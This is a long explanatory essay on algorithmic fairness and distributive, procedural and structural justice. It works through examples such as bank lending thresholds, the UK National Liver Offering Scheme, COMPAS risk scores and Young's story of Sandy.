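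The bank in the lending example could level down too. Its single cut-off gives loans to 88.9% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 66.7% in group B. It could close the gap by refusing 100 of A's 400 high scorers, chosen by lottery. About 80 of those 100 would have repaid, so the true positive rate in A would fall to 240 out of 360, or 66.7%, matching B's. Nobody in B would gain a loan as a result.

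The bank could instead raise the rate in B to 88.9%. It would have to lend to about 267 more low scorers there, of whom about 53 would repay and 213 would default. If a good loan earns the bank one unit and a bad one loses one, levelling down costs 60 units and levelling up costs 160. Levelling down also causes fewer wrong decisions. A program instructed to equalize true positive rates while losing as little profit or accuracy as possible would therefore level down, even if nobody intended it to.

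In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell examined how common this is. They found that many fairness methods reach parity by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst off. They also found that researchers usually did not measure or report enough to justify these losses. They propose setting a minimum rate for every group. If the bank had to accept at least 75% of creditworthy applicants in each group, it could keep its decisions for A unchanged and make 100 more loans to low scorers in B, although about 80 of those borrowers would default.

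In reply, the egalitarian philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin accept that levelling down makes a distribution more just in one respect, but they do not conclude that anyone should do it, because justice must be weighed against other values, including people's welfare. Temkin also questions the assumption that a change can be better in some respect only if it is better for someone.

Parfit thought the objection worked only against people who consider inequality bad in itself. Someone might instead object to the gap between A and B because it results from past discrimination, which refusing loans to 100 people in A would not remedy. An egalitarian can also rule out waste from the start. Kuppler and colleagues illustrate equality of outcome with two units of a good and three candidates, and consider only distributions that give out both units, even though giving out fewer might produce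 a more equal result.

These replies defend equality as a value, but they don't justify a bank enforcing equal rates without checking who gains. A bank told to "reduce the gap" also needs to be told which losses are acceptable.

### Benefit, claim and pattern

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer a way to make these decisions explicit. To define fairness between groups, they say, someone has to choose four things:

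1. **The benefit.** How much does each combination of decision and outcome help or harm the person concerned?
2. **The groups.** Which groups should be compared?
3. **The claim.** Which people have an equal claim to the benefit? In an earlier version of the framework, Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, allow the claim to rest on need, merit, responsibility or desert.
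4. **The pattern.** Should the average benefit be equal across groups, or should it follow maximin, priority or sufficiency?

Requiring equal true positive rates in lending, for instance, means assuming that a loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay, that only those people have a claim to one, and that the benefit should be distributed equally among them. Baumann and colleagues, like Heidari and colleagues, trace the standard measures to moral assumptions, but they allow the benefit to depend on the decision and the outcome together. They also point out that every standard measure requires equality, so a builder who only chooses among those measures never considers other ways to distribute the benefit.

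A new cancer drug illustrates the framework. It cures everyone who takes it, but some patients then suffer severe side effects for a year. On a scale where losing a year of full health counts as −1, a cured patient without side effects scores 0, an untreated patient −0.4, and a patient with side effects −0.8. The drug is worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and the hospital treats exactly the patients above that threshold. Fewer of them come from the minority group, whose members are more likely to have side effects.

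Statistical parity would require the hospital to treat more minority patients, fewer majority patients, or both. A minority patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects has an expected utility of −0.48 with the drug and −0.4 without it, so treatment makes her worse off. A majority patient with a 60% chance has an expected utility of −0.32 with the drug, so she is worse off if the hospital stops treating her. Parity could therefore leave both groups worse off. Maximin would rule this out because it requires the hospital to do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

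The bank can run the same check. Suppose every applicant has an equal claim, a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower, and a refusal is worth 0. The results depend on how much a default hurts:

| Average benefit per applicant, A / B | Default does no harm | Default costs the borrower 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off (400 / 200 loans) | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.23 |
| Statistical parity (300 / 300 loans) | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.35 / 0.20 |

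In both columns, statistical parity narrows the gap. If default does no harm, it also helps group B, so egalitarians and followers of maximin would both prefer it to the single cut-off. If the harm from default is 0.5, statistical parity makes B worse off, and followers of maximin would prefer the single cut-off. Their preference switches when a default harms the borrower a quarter as much as a repaid loan benefits her. Two people who agree about justice might therefore disagree about the algorithm because one thinks default does more harm.

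Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that such benefits are difficult to measure in practice, and that some theories, including Nozick's, do not fit their framework. The framework can also lead to rules that a bank, for example, would find hard to explain to the applicants it refused. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) looked for the decision rules that best balance the decision-maker's goals and fairness, for a wide range of benefits and patterns. As in the Broward County study, the best rules use a separate cut-off for each group, but sometimes the cut-off is a maximum, so the rule accepts people who are less likely to succeed and rejects others in the same group who are more likely to.

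### From individuals to groups

Most theories of distributive justice concern what individuals receive, while the measures compare groups. It is tempting to replace "every person" with "every group's average", but this can give absurd results. Hertweck and colleagues describe a case in which 95% of one group have barely enough to survive and 5% of another group do. To put numbers on it, let 5 be enough:

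| | Most members | The rest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95 people at 5.1 | 5 people at 0 | 4.8 |
| Group 2 | 95 people at 4.9 | 5 people at 20 | 5.7 |

In group 2, 95 people are starving, compared with 5 in group 1, even though group 2 has enough on average and group 1 does not. Maximin has a similar problem, since a policy that helps the group with the lowest average may overlook the poorest people if their group also has many rich members.

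A theory of justice describes the ideal distribution among individuals, and real systems always fall short of it. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the purpose of group measures is to check whether these shortfalls mainly affect one group. If the ideal is that everyone has enough, the measure should compare the share of each group that doesn't have enough. If the ideal is that every creditworthy applicant gets a loan, it should compare the share of creditworthy applicants in each group who are refused, which is equivalent to comparing true positive rates.

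Both checks are necessary. If a bank clerk tossed a coin to decide each loan application, the groups would have equal chances, but many creditworthy people would still go without loans. Conversely, suppose six workers earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. Maximin depends only on the lowest wage, so it gives the same result whether the three lowest-paid workers all belong to a marginalized group or the two groups are spread across the scale. Hertweck and colleagues think that someone who cares about the worst off has good reason to care about that difference too.

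On this account, people with quite different theories of justice can use the same group measure, and a bank that passes it has not shown that its lending is just. A bank that insists on equal shortfalls can still level down by increasing the shortfalls in the better-off group. Hertweck and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that a minimum standard for each group may sometimes be better, although some people would see any large remaining gap as unjust.

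### The scope of the difference principle

Computer scientists often call an algorithm "Rawlsian" if it follows maximin, but Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, which includes the constitution, the courts, property law, the economy and the family (Prindle Institute, 2026). Kuppler and colleagues therefore treat decisions by banks, hospitals and employment agencies as matters of "local justice", for which theories of the basic structure give little guidance.

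Rawls also had a different idea of the worst off. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that he wanted to improve the total or average position of a least advantaged group, not just the position of the single worst-off person. Group measures also concern groups, but Rawls illustrated his principle with social classes, and group B is not a class. It may include wealthy people, while some of the poorest applicants may be in A. Rawls also gave fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle, so an algorithm that follows maximin alone leaves out a condition he thought more important.

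A defender might reply that if every institution did its best for the worst off, society as a whole would do so too. This is not always true. Suppose a lender and an employer each choose between two plans:

| | Equal plan, A / B | Unequal plan, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | 3 / 3 | 9 / 2 |
| Employer | 3 / 3 | 2 / 9 |
| Both together | 6 / 6 | 11 / 11 |

Under maximin, the lender and the employer both choose the equal plan, and each group ends up with 6. If both had chosen the unequal plan, each group would have ended up with 11. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, argue that the unfairness in two distributions can cancel out, and that two fair distributions can be unfair together. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) likewise concludes that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make society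 fair.

The example works because the group that loses at the bank gains at work. If the employer's unequal plan also favoured A by 9 to 2, the two unequal plans together would give A 18 and B 4, and each institution would help B by choosing equality. Disadvantages often accumulate like this, as when a bad credit record makes it harder to rent a home or get a job. So maximin may still be a sensible rule of thumb for a lender whose applicants face similar disadvantages elsewhere, but the lender would need evidence about their lives to defend it.

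A credit score that every lender, landlord and employer used might be important enough to count as part of the basic structure. Even then, Rawls's principle would apply to the combined effect of the score, taxes, schools and the rest of that structure, so a government might do more for the worst off by leaving the score unchanged and spending more on benefits.

### Allocating livers in the United Kingdom

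A liver cannot be divided among everyone who needs one, and taxes cannot compensate a patient who dies while waiting. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donor organs in the United Kingdom, has used an algorithm to decide which patient is next in line for a liver from a donor who died after a brain injury. These donors provide about half of all donated livers. Each time one of these livers becomes available, the National Liver Offering Scheme compares adult patients across the country and offers it to the one with the highest score.

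The charity British Liver Trust explains that the health service considered three goals:

- **Need:** give the liver to the patient most likely to die without it.
- **Utility:** give it to the patient likely to live longest after a transplant.
- **Benefit:** give it to the patient whose life it will extend the most.

The service chose benefit. For each patient, the algorithm estimates the chance of being alive in five years with this particular liver, and the chance without a transplant. The difference between the two is the score. Three invented patients show how the goals diverge:

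| Patient | Alive in 5 years without a transplant | Alive in 5 years with one | Difference | Goal that favours this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 10% | 60% | 50 points | Need |
| Nora | 20% | 85% | 65 points | Benefit |
| Rosa | 60% | 95% | 35 points | Utility |

A patient can score highly by being very ill or by having good prospects after surgery, and a percentage point counts the same either way. Despite its name, the utility goal is not utilitarian. Rosa would live longest after a transplant, but she would probably survive for five years without one. A utilitarian who cared about five-year survival would choose Nora, because the liver would make the most difference to her.

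Paul loses under this scheme. Most countries' systems would have put him first because they prioritize the sickest patients. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might also choose him, depending on how much extra weight she gives to his poor prospects.

Rosa's position depends on the five-year limit. Suppose she is 25 and Nora is 65. If both were alive after five years, Rosa might expect another 40 years and Nora another 12. Multiplying those years by the differences in the table gives an expected later gain of 14 years for Rosa and 7.8 for Nora. The score leaves out these years, so young people rank no higher for the long lives they could have. The limit also affects who counts as worst off. Paul has the worst prospects today, but Rosa would have had the shortest life if she died while waiting.

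In *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), PSC Support (a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease) and other patient groups asked for a review of the weight the algorithm gives to a recipient's age. They also asked for experts to check the calculation, and for the scheme to consider quality of life, which a measure of survival leaves out. Some patients are very unwell for years without being close to death, and their suffering does not raise their scores.

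Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. The scheme was meant to achieve these results, but they are averages for all patients, and overall deaths can fall while one group waits longer than before. Allen and colleagues note that the scheme's monitors investigate signs that some patients are at a disadvantage. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* records an early concern about the number of offers going to patients with liver cancer.

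The algorithm does not cover livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. Those livers still go to a transplant centre rather than a named patient, and doctors there choose who receives them, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. A 2025 review considered whether to keep or change the national scheme. PSC Support responded to a draft that September, complaining that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. It wanted them in place before or alongside any redesign.

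The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 kept the national scheme. That December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement its conclusions. Counting more than five years of survival would help younger patients like Rosa, but it would also make the score depend more on long-range forecasts, and doctors already find it hard to predict how long a patient will live after a transplant.

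## Fair procedure as distinct from fair results

A patient who doesn't get a liver may have a complaint even if the liver went to the right person. Suppose a clerk had mistyped one of Paul's blood results and refused to check it when he asked. If Nora would have ranked first anyway, the mistake didn't change who got the liver, but Paul could still say the health service had treated him unfairly. How much weight his complaint deserves depends on how procedure and result are related, and Rawls described three possible relations in *A Theory of Justice*.

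### The cake, the trial and the bet

Perfect procedural justice requires a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure, and a procedure that is certain to produce that result. In Rawls's example, a group divides a cake, and equal shares are assumed to be fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last slice. She will cut it equally because that gives her the largest slice she can be sure of getting.

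A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he is guilty, but no rules of evidence can guarantee it. A court may convict an innocent person even when everyone follows the rules, and Rawls regarded this as an injustice though nobody is at fault.

Gambling illustrates pure procedural justice, where only the procedure makes a result right. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whoever wins. But the bets must actually take place. Nobody could justify taking one gambler's money and giving it to another just because fair bets might have had the same result.

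A program that pays a pension to everyone over a certain age comes close to perfect procedural justice, provided it has the correct dates of birth. A lottery among people with equal claims is pure procedural justice. Most predictive systems resemble the trial. If loans should go to the people who would repay them, the bank in the lending example makes the wrong decision about 240 of its 1,200 applicants, however carefully it follows its rules. The bank therefore can't fully justify its decision to the 80 creditworthy people it refused in group B by saying that it followed its rules.

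Nozick would instead classify lending as pure procedural justice, because he thought the right set of borrowers was whichever one free agreements produce. People who disagree about whether a fair procedure is enough may really disagree about whether a right result exists independently of the procedure.

### Why people care about the process

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran experiments comparing ways of settling disputes. People generally thought a procedure fairer if it let both sides present their own evidence, even though someone else made the decision. Psychologists now call this opportunity "voice". In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules for a fair procedure. It should treat people consistently, suppress bias, use accurate information, allow mistakes to be corrected, represent those affected and meet ordinary ethical standards.

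The psychologist Tom Tyler added neutrality and respectful treatment, and tested such ideas outside the laboratory. In 1984 he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and a year later he interviewed 804 of them again. Among those who had dealt with the authorities, how fair they thought the process was influenced their later attitudes to the law more than whether they won or lost. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) retells a story from Tyler's work with Allan Lind about a woman who left court angry even though the judge had dismissed her traffic ticket, because the judge had never heard the evidence she had prepared.

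An experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) helps explain her reaction. They set work targets for 179 students. Some could comment before the experimenters fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. But those who spoke afterwards, when it could make no difference, rated it fairer than those who had no say did. People apparently value being heard for its own sake. The experiment also suggests that an institution could make people feel fairly treated by holding hearings that change nothing, so an applicant's satisfaction is weak evidence of a fair procedure.

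### What designers can build in

Designers can turn several of these demands into features of a system, though each leaves a problem unsolved:

| Demand | What a bank could do | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable information | Leave out data that applicants object to | Predictions may get worse |
| Consistency | Apply one written rule to everybody | A bad rule harms people consistently |
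| Reasons | Tell applicants which facts lowered their scores | They may be unable to change those facts |
| Hearing | Let applicants add facts before the decision | Staff may ignore what they say |
| Appeal | Have a different person check refusals | Only people who appeal benefit |
| Lottery | Draw lots among equal claims | Someone must judge which claims are equal |

The demands can also conflict with each other. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, gives the example of a program that fines every speeding driver the same amount. It doesn't favour politicians over other drivers, but it can't make allowances for someone rushing to hospital to see a sick relative. A hearing would let the driver explain, but would also give officials discretion, which they may use unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2019 study by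 Albright of judges who could override a risk tool's bail recommendations. The judges more often imposed cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was black.

### Which information people think it fair to use

One way to decide what information a system may use is to ask the public. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 Americans about ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. They told participants that judges in Broward County used a program to help decide whom to release on bail. For each kind of information, they gave a sample question and asked on a seven-point scale whether using that information was fair. The figures below come from the 196 participants who were experienced online survey workers. The other 380, whom a survey company had recruited to resemble the population, ranked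 the items similarly but agreed with each other less.

| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Drug use | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
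| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

More than half of these participants thought five of the ten items were unfair, although none of the five directly records race or sex. Participants also rated each item on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, reliable, private, a matter of choice, or a cause of breaking bail. A simple statistical model could use a person's ratings to predict whether she would call an item fair, with 88% accuracy in one sample and 87% in the other. Because a single model worked for most people, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason about fairness in similar ways but disagree about the facts, especially about what causes what.

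If that is right, better evidence could settle some moral disputes about data. But people might decide that a question is unfair and then call it irrelevant to justify their verdict. To check for this, the researchers had another group rate the properties without asking them about fairness, and the ratings were very similar. This eases the worry, though people may judge fairness without being asked to.

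The team's companion study, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned such judgments into a measure for a whole model. For a set of features F:

process fairness of F = people who think every feature in F is fair to use / people asked

This measure is demanding. If ten people each object to a different one of ten features, every feature has 90% support, but a model that uses all ten scores 0. Adding a feature can never raise the score, and a model that uses no information scores 100% even though it can't distinguish between people. In two variants, people judge whether a feature is still fair to use if it improves accuracy, or if it makes false predictions more common in one group. The second condition reduced support considerably, and reduced it more among very liberal participants than among very conservative ones.

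### Comparing how a model reasons

A list of features doesn't show what a model does with them. A model might have access to race and hardly use it, or might count debt more heavily against some applicants than others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, therefore propose that similar people in different groups should receive decisions by similar reasoning. Their test has four steps:

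1. Choose 100 pairs of people who are as alike as possible, with one member of each pair from each group.
2. For each person, calculate how much every feature raised or lowered the model's prediction.
3. Compare the two groups' sets of explanations with a statistical test.
4. Count the model as unfair if the test's *p*-value is 0.05 or less, meaning that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

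On the COMPAS data, a model with three features only weakly related to race got the best possible score of 1. Even so, the share of people it predicted would reoffend differed by 18 percentage points between black defendants and others. The model treated similar cases alike, but the mix of cases differed between the two groups.

A high *p*-value also doesn't prove that the reasoning is the same in both groups, because the test may have missed a difference. A more basic problem is that the explanations themselves can be misleading. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review experiments in which researchers built discriminatory models that standard explanation methods made look fair. They conclude that explanations calculated after training can never certify that a model's procedure is fair. Some designers instead build the requirement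 into training. For example, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) describes a method that keeps explanations the same across groups for people with the same actual outcome, which is the comparison equalized odds uses.

### When a fairer process widens a gap

A fairer process often also narrows the gaps between groups. In their companion study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine features in ProPublica's data. The models whose features people found most acceptable had similar error rates for white and non-white defendants, and the same pattern appeared in data on police stops in New York. These fairer models were less accurate, since many people objected to the use of age, which was highly informative.

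Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say the gaps were small because the accepted features had little connection with race, and they warn that this won't be true everywhere. The gaps may also be small partly because a model with very little information treats almost everybody alike, whatever its features are.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the bank in the lending example could also read applicants' phone records, which most of them consider an invasion of privacy. From the records, it could identify 20 low scorers in group A and 100 in group B who pay their bills reliably, and 60% of these people in each group would repay a loan. If the bank lends to them too, it reaches 332 of the 360 creditworthy applicants in A (92.2%) and 220 of the 240 in B (91.7%). If it respects the applicants' objections, it reaches only 88.9% and 66.7%. The bank then has to choose between using records that most applicants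 don't want it to read and accepting a gap of 22 points. It could ask for consent, but an applicant who badly needs a loan may not feel free to refuse.

In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training models to use a fairer procedure can either narrow or widen the gap in results between groups. They penalized models during training for making decisions in different ways about similar people in different groups. Across six real datasets and one artificial one, average accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.5%, and the average gap in favourable decisions fell from 19 points to 12. But on the COMPAS data, the gap grew from 23.9 to 26.1 points. The average may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers had altered three of the real datasets to make them more unequal. When they trained models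 for statistical parity instead, the gaps shrank, but only because the models counted membership of the disadvantaged group in a person's favour.

Appeals can widen gaps too. Suppose every creditworthy applicant whom the bank refused could get a loan by appealing, but 60% of the 40 in A appeal and only 10% of the 80 in B, perhaps because they have less time or less confidence with paperwork. The true positive rate rises to 95.6% in A and 70% in B, so the gap grows from 22 points to almost 26. Nobody is worse off, and eight more people in B have loans. Because the bank wrongly refused a larger share of its creditworthy applicants in B, the gap would narrow if both groups appealed at the same rate, and it widens only if A's appeal rate is more than three times B's. The bank could rely less on appeals by reviewing a sample of refusals itself and inviting those applicants to add information.

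### The case for lotteries

Sometimes no review can separate the applicants. Suppose the bank has 600 applicants with the same high score but money for only 300 loans. It could choose by date of application, but that would favour people who heard about the loans early. A lottery would give everyone with the same claim an equal chance.

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, the only way to satisfy them equally is to give it to neither. A lottery avoids that waste and gives each person a chance at the good, which partly substitutes for receiving it. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies this reasoning to machine learning and argues that uncertain predictions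 are often a poor basis for always putting the same people last.

Caiata and colleagues derive lotteries from the idea of equal voice. In their model, a group of *N* people must choose an option that affects them all, and each person assigns 1/*N* of the probability to the option she likes best. If two people out of three prefer the same option, the group chooses it with probability two thirds. If the group is choosing who gets a single prize and everyone wants it, each person has an equal chance of winning. Caiata and colleagues prove that such a procedure can be incompatible with the best result by other standards, such as the greatest total welfare. It ignores how strongly each person needs the prize, which would be hard to defend when allocating livers for transplant.

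The usual objection to lotteries is that they throw away information. How much they throw away depends on who takes part:

| Lottery for 300 loans | Chance for high / low scorers | Loans to A / B | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 50% / 0% | 200 / 100 | 240 |
| Chances in proportion to scores | 40% / 10% | 180 / 120 | 204 |
| Everyone has the same chance | 25% / 25% | 150 / 150 | 150 |

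A lottery among high scorers doesn't reduce the expected number of repaid loans, because the bank can't tell which of them are better risks. Giving low scorers a chance reduces it by 36 in the second row and 90 in the third. A defender of the second row could answer that 120 low scorers are creditworthy and would otherwise be refused loans, possibly by every lender. If ten banks each gave them an independent 10% chance, a low scorer who applied to all ten would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one loan. But four in five low scorers would default, so the argument is stronger for goods that don't harm recipients, such as places on a training course.

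### Reasons for a free person

Someone who is refused because of a score may learn nothing about why, unlike the loser of a lottery, who can learn that her claim was as good as the winner's. Some laws require lenders to explain refusals, but many philosophers think people have a moral claim to reasons whatever the law requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate Vredenburgh bases this claim on people's need to speak up for themselves. They need to know in advance how an institution makes decisions, so they can plan, and afterwards how it reached a particular decision, so they can correct mistakes. Others think that giving people reasons is part of treating them with respect, even if the reasons have no practical use.

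Those two purposes call for different explanations. An applicant who wants to find an error needs to know which facts counted most against her. If she wants to plan, it may be more useful to hear that she would get a loan after paying off one of her cards. The claim doesn't depend on whether explanations make people more satisfied, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), one experiment found that openness about an algorithm made it seem fairer, while another found no significant effect.

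In *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, Schultz (2026) argues that a prediction can't justify a bank's decision to an applicant, even if she understands exactly how the bank reached it. For Rawls, free people can form and revise their own idea of a good life, and their claims carry weight simply because they make them. In Schultz's view, an algorithm can't regard anyone as free because it has no mind. It treats a person as something to predict, even when it gives only a probability, as in Schultz's hypothetical case of a court that refuses bail because a tool gives the defendant a 75% chance of fleeing.

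One reply is that prediction and respect for freedom are compatible. People predict what their friends will do without thinking them any less free, and judges estimated flight risk long before they had software. If predicting a defendant's behaviour wrongs him, human judges who do it wrong him too. The objection also seems weaker for loans, since a bank that expects a default declines a risk, whereas a court that expects a defendant to flee locks him up for something he hasn't done.

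Schultz considers another reply: leaving the decision to a human. He thinks this works only if the human has reasons apart from the score, because a judge who merely repeats the score adds nothing. Suppose the judge says that the defendant missed two earlier court dates. The defendant can respond, perhaps by showing that he was in hospital. But if the judge says only that 75% of people with the same score flee, the defendant has nothing comparable to answer.

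## Equal standing and structural injustice

Some political philosophers think that justice is mainly about disadvantages such as living in a district where employers don't recruit and landlords don't do repairs. A defendant from such a district could still face these disadvantages after a judge had heard him out, given him good reasons and reached the right decision. In these philosophers' view, people who study only how an institution distributes benefits or makes decisions have started with the wrong question.

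### Standing as an equal

*What Is the Point of Equality?* (Anderson, 1999) criticizes luck egalitarianism partly to make room for a view that starts from what egalitarian movements have fought for. These movements opposed hierarchies in which some people could exclude, exploit or command others because of their race, sex or caste. Disabled people campaigned for public spaces they could use and against stereotypes of incompetence. Gay and lesbian people wanted to live openly without fear. Extra money alone would not have given either group what it wanted. Anderson concludes that the aim of equality is to end oppression and create a community whose members stand as equals.

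Philosophers call this view relational equality. In Anderson's sense, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify her actions by principles the other can accept. How much people have still matters, because those with too little end up at the mercy of others. Everyone therefore needs lifelong access to the means to live decently and take part in the economy and public life.

Having enough to take part as an equal sometimes means having the same as everyone else, as with votes, but usually it doesn't. Americans need to be able to read English to take part as equals, but they don't need a doctorate in literature. Someone who cannot walk may need more money than others to get around. It is also not unjust that some people play cards badly, as long as nobody's status depends on cards.

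On this view, how much a gap in lending matters depends on what the loans are for. Being refused a loan for a holiday hardly affects a person's standing, though it would still be an insult if the bank refused her because of her race. Being refused a loan for the deposit on a flat may leave a family homeless, which Anderson calls "a condition of profound unfreedom". That family would have a complaint even if the bank had refused equal shares of groups A and B. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022), which applies Anderson's theory to hiring, argues that existing debates about algorithms address parts of relational equality but not all of it.

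### Sandy's search for a flat

The political theorist Iris Marion Young was interested in injustice that can arise even when everyone behaves decently. Her *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. Sandy has to move because a developer is buying her building to convert it into flats for sale. She would like to live nearer to work, since she spends more than three hours a day on buses.

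A letting agent goes out of his way to help, but the flats near the mall are too expensive. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. Sandy decides she will have to drive to work, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car. After two months she finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes from the mall. The landlord, like most landlords there, wants three months' rent as a deposit. Sandy doesn't have it, and she now faces homelessness.

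Young thinks Sandy suffers an injustice, although nobody has wronged her. She has a steady job and has followed the rules. Anyone could predict that a city with this housing market would have too few cheap flats, so her trouble isn't bad luck. It results from the ordinary choices of buyers, lenders, developers and planners, and from where earlier planners put roads and railways. Young calls the combined effect of these rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings a structure. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog, adds that other people benefit from the practices that put Sandy in this position.

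Nozick would disagree. Every transfer in the story was voluntary, so if the owners were entitled to their property, he would see misfortune but no injustice. Young acknowledges that some people will reject her judgment and assumes for the rest of the lecture that it is right. The story therefore won't persuade a committed libertarian, but it shows why someone who looks only for a wrongdoer or a biased decision would find nothing to object to.

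### A fair loan for an evicted tenant

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, describes a similar tenant who receives a loan allocated by an algorithm. Mandy is a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate, and she can't afford anywhere else. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans and builds an equal-opportunity measure into the algorithm that allocates them. Mandy gets the maximum amount. The company announces that it has put social justice into practice, but rents are as high as before, and Mandy will probably sink into debt.

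Kasirzadeh argues that most fairness measures come from theories of distributive justice and so concern only who gets what. Such a measure can show that a company distributed its loans fairly, but not that the company helped create the need for them.

Suppose 60 families from each of two groups, A and B, are looking for a home, only 90 flats are available, and every family needs a loan for the deposit. A lender who favours group A might leave 10 families in A and 20 in B without a flat. A lender who equalizes the groups' chances would leave 15 in each. The equal split is an improvement if the first lender was biased, but 30 families are left without a flat either way.

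The argument is stronger against the fairness measures than against theories of distributive justice. Rawls meant his theory for the basic structure of society, which is also Young's starting point. In Mandy's case, unlike Sandy's, one powerful company did much of the damage, so a critic could blame the company. A loan can sometimes help, too. Sandy had found a flat and needed only the deposit, so a fair lender might have kept her family housed. Kasirzadeh accepts that distributive and structural justice complement each other.

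### Formal and substantive algorithmic fairness

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, turns this kind of criticism into a method. Green distinguishes formal algorithmic fairness, which examines the inputs and outputs of a single decision, from substantive algorithmic fairness, which also examines how people came to differ before the decision and what happens to them afterwards.

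Green illustrates the difference with a perfectly accurate tool for predicting reoffending, which would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. Black defendants in the United States have higher rates of reoffending, which Green attributes to past and present discrimination. A court that followed the tool would therefore jail a larger share of them and add to the disadvantages that produced the higher rates.

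Green therefore thinks the impossibility theorem looks like a tragic limit on justice only because people consider the decision in isolation. The conflict between fairness measures becomes troubling when oppression has made a group more likely to have the "bad" outcome and the decision then punishes people for that prediction. Reformers can work on either condition. Green compares this with university admissions, where people argue over whether to hold everyone to one standard or give disadvantaged applicants extra credit. Better schools would reduce the difference between applicants, and more routes to a good life without a degree would make each admission decision matter less.

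The method has three steps. The table shows how Green applies them to detention before trial, and how the example bank might use them.

| Step | Detention before trial | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask whether the group difference reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes it worse | Green answers yes to both | Depends on why group B repays less often and what a refusal costs |
| 2a. Look for reforms before the decision | Better education, welfare and housing; fewer minor crimes on the books | Better schools and jobs for group B |
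| 2b. Look for reforms after the decision | Less detention; help for people at high risk | Public guarantees for rent deposits |
| 3. Ask whether an algorithm would help | Find people who need support; clear old criminal records | Find people who qualify for a guarantee |

If both answers in step 1 are no, Green is content to use the ordinary fairness measures.

### Support instead of jail

The reform in row 2b shows how much can change without any change to the model. Suppose Broward County kept its COMPAS scores but offered help, such as housing or transport to court, to everyone with a medium or high score, instead of considering them for jail. By ProPublica's counts, the same errors would then have different consequences:

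| Error | Black / white defendants | If the score leads to jail | If the score leads to an offer of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, but no new arrest | 44.8% / 23.5% | They lose their freedom needlessly | They get an offer they may not need |
| Low score, but a new arrest | 28.0% / 47.7% | They go free and are arrested again | They miss help that might have prevented the arrest |

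As the scores are used now, black defendants have the stronger complaint. If the scores were used to offer help, white defendants would have the stronger complaint, because the tool more often overlooks white defendants who will be arrested again. The help might also change who reoffends, so the percentages are only a starting point.

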